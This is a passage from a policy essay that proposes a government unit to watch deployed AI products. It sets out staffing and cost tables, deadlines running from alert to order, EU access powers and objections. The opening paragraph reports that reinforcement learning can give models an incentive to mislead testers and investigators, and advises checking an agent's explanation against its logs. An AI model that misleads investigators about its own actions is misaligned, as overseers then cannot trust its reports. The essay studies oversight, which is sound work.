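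They also argue that an office that received 50 reports might be unable to compare them, because there are no standards for describing an AI incident or analysing it afterwards. They add that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for its results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable remedy. An investigator who asks an agent why it deleted a file should therefore check the answer against the log.

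The memo argues that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. It recommends infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice tries to reduce this reluctance by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may ease companies' legal concerns slightly.

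These are good proposals, and an independent channel for reports would have given Transluce an obvious place to send its findings. But they don't replace monitoring, because somebody still has to notice the incident.

Dividing the work among several bodies is probably the most practical arrangement. The supervisor should run the alert desk, because only it can issue an order in response to an alert. A shared laboratory could build the instruments. A levy on the companies could pay for the desk and the laboratory, and researchers could check the work of both.

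### How many people would it take?

The figures below are an estimate for a minimum unit, not a published government budget. A desk that never closes needs 8,760 hours of work a year. One employee who works 210 eight-hour days, after holidays, illness and training, provides 1,680 hours. Each desk therefore takes 5.2 people, and two desks take 11, rounded up. With only one desk, a long telephone call would stop the unit from reading new alerts.

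| Function | Hours | People |
|---|---|---|
| Checking alerts, two analysts at a time | Always | 11 |
| Building and repeating tests | Office hours, one on call | 8 |
| Company data feeds and checks for gaps | Office hours, one on call | 6 |
| Specialists in medicine, security and child protection | Office hours, some on call | 5 |
| Lawyers | Office hours, one on call | 4 |
| Directors who can sign an order, and administration | Office hours, one on call | 4 |
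| Contact with companies and foreign authorities | Office hours | 2 |
| **Total** | | **40** |

That is about the size of the AI Office's safety unit, which already has other work. The cost estimate uses the top salary in the AI Office's job advertisements and assumes the queries go to a model ten times as expensive as GPT-4.1, at 6.6 cents per question and answer.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
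|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 × $120,000, doubled for pensions, offices and night pay | $9.6 million |
| Nightly questions | 50 chatbots × 1,000 questions × 365 nights | $1.2 million |
| Nightly agent tasks | 20 agents × 200 tasks × 365 nights, at $1 each | $1.5 million |
| Tests after an alert | 100 alerts × 30,000 questions | $0.2 million |
| A second model that checks the answers | The same again as the three lines above | $2.9 million |
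| Servers, storage and decoys | Assumption | $1 million |
| **Total** | | **$16.4 million** |

Paying the 25 analysts and engineers $300,000 each would add $4.5 million in salaries. Even then, the unit would cost much less than some related projects. The UK has assigned £70 million to a new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre. At the rate OpenAI was paying to search its own agents' records, it would spend the unit's annual budget in about a month.

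The estimate depends most on the number of alerts. Two analysts on duty around the clock could handle 96 alerts a day at half an hour each. If the companies' totals were divided into 10,000 groups and 1% of them crossed their limits each day because of news stories or school holidays, those 100 alerts alone would be more than the analysts could handle. Doubling the number of analysts would cost another $2.6 million, so the unit would do better to adjust the limits first.

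### Sixteen hours from alert to order

A unit also needs deadlines, or an alert could wait for a meeting. The proposed limits below run from the moment the alert appears.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | An analyst opens the alert and looks for an obvious error, such as a broken test program |
| 2 hours | An engineer repeats the test from fresh accounts and compares it with earlier results |
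| 3 hours | The analyst telephones the provider's duty engineer and orders the provider to preserve its logs |
| 8 hours | The provider explains what changed, and a specialist judges how serious the harm could be |
| 12 hours | A director and a lawyer close the case, publish a warning or restrict the product, and inform foreign authorities |
| 16 hours | The provider has carried out the order, and the engineer tests the product again |

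The two-hour limit is tight for rare faults. Sending 30,000 questions in an hour takes more than eight a second, and a company may block an ordinary account that does this. The unit would need many accounts, or would have to start with a few hundred questions close to the one that caused the alert.

If a test had raised the alarm as soon as Grok began undressing women in photographs, Grok would have produced about 180,000 images in 16 hours at its average rate. That is still a terrible number, but far lower than the roughly 1.9 million produced in the week before Ofcom contacted X. When an agent is already attacking a hospital, the director should be able to give the order without waiting for the provider's explanation. Companies will still need their own off switches for faults that do their damage within minutes, as Knight Capital's did.

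Exercises could show whether the deadlines are realistic. For example, a provider could agree to put a harmless fault into a product without telling the analysts when. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes a related check of countries, which covers records of somebody detecting and dealing with abnormal AI behaviour since 2024, as well as laws that require logs.

### Which powers would the unit need?

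The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, clarifies what the EU's AI Office may demand. Access to a general-purpose model can include its weights, its source code and everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can require a minimum speed, which would solve the problem of the 30,000 questions. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that it can't learn the questions.

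The provider knows that a test is coming, because the Commission must first send it a decision that specifies the access and the deadline. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also calls the AI Office's technical dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the compulsory powers for cases where these aren't enough. Dialogue is sensible for improving a risk assessment, but a provider with weeks of warning could repair a fault before anyone measured it. A monitoring unit should have an explicit right to use undisclosed customer accounts, even if the company's terms of use forbid it.

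Gardhouse and colleagues call for regulators to have ongoing visibility into how AI agents behave. They argue that providers can meet most of their duties to update documents with periodic reports, which may not tell regulators enough. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) cites American nuclear power stations, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. The comparison fits best for agents that a company uses only internally, since no customers or journalists would notice a fault. But a reactor has known limits for temperature and pressure, whereas a law on AI data would have to specify which measurements matter, how often the company must send them and when the supervisor must delete them.

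Until then, the AI Office could make more regular use of its existing right to demand documents. Christoph suggests sending requests to every company that has signed the code of practice, which would reveal gaps before an incident does. This would be closer to an annual inspection than to a continuous data feed.

**Temporary product restrictions.** The July 2026 regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act. The second condition could make it hard to act overnight. A chatbot that suddenly doubles the dose of a medicine is dangerous whether or not its provider has broken the Act, and proving an infringement may take weeks.

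Keeping a whole model off the market would also affect every hospital and bank that uses it for something else. A unit would more often need a narrower order, such as one to restore last week's version, disconnect one tool or block one type of answer for minors. To prevent abuse, such an order could expire after 14 days unless a court or a second official confirmed it.

A warning to other countries can name the product, version and fault without including anyone's conversations. *The Law of Stop* cites a recommendation by Vieira Machado, Gor and Bilgin for a legal right of access to incident data across borders. According to ML Strategies, the White House's AI Action Plan calls for a centre to share information about AI threats among operators of critical infrastructure. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) offers the British institute's expertise to other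 countries and asks for an international agreement under which developers report incidents quickly. The 17 days without new models are a reason to provide for the sharing of warnings in a treaty or law beforehand, because a government could otherwise stop it with a telephone call.

### Why people might not want this

The most serious objection is that a government could use the system to read what people tell a chatbot. That would be more intrusive than the American audit trail, which opponents are challenging in court because it records people's share trades. Totals and automatic notices avoid most of this problem, but a later government could still add a category for criticism of its policies and ask for the number of such conversations in each town. The law should list the permitted categories, require every change to be published, and require a judge's approval before an official reads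 an identifiable person's conversation. If a country has no courts that could enforce these limits, its citizens may be safer without the feed.

Hackers would also want the data. In November 2026 someone attacked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI tools, so a government can't simply promise that its computers are safe. The best protection is for the supervisor to hold little data. If the companies keep the conversations and the supervisor deletes raw records at the end of each investigation, a thief would find mainly counts, along with the records of current cases.

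Companies worry with some reason about trade secrets, because an inspector with an employee's access could see an unreleased model. EU rules require outside experts to keep such information confidential and follow security protocols. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must look at shared ownership and staff, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A company can object to an expert who doesn't meet the criteria. These safeguards seem adequate for a test, though a 12-month review period is short for an engineer who hopes to return to a much better-paid job.

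A supervisor can also come to depend on the companies in less obvious ways. If OpenAI's model checks the answers in the nightly tests, it will sometimes judge OpenAI's own product. The unit should use models from at least two providers, or run a downloadable model on its own computers, and have people read a random sample of the answers. It should also use its own test accounts and decoys alongside the companies' data, because they would still work if a company stopped sending data.

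Companies might relax their own monitoring if the state did some of it for them. An engineer who knows that 40 officials are watching may be slower to read the next alert. Sidhu and colleagues consider outside monitoring an addition to monitoring by the providers, who see far more. The law can preserve companies' incentive to monitor by treating a fault more severely if the supervisor finds it first. A provider that reports the double doses on the first evening might only have to repair the fault, whereas one that learns of them from the supervisor would also have to explain why its programs missed them.
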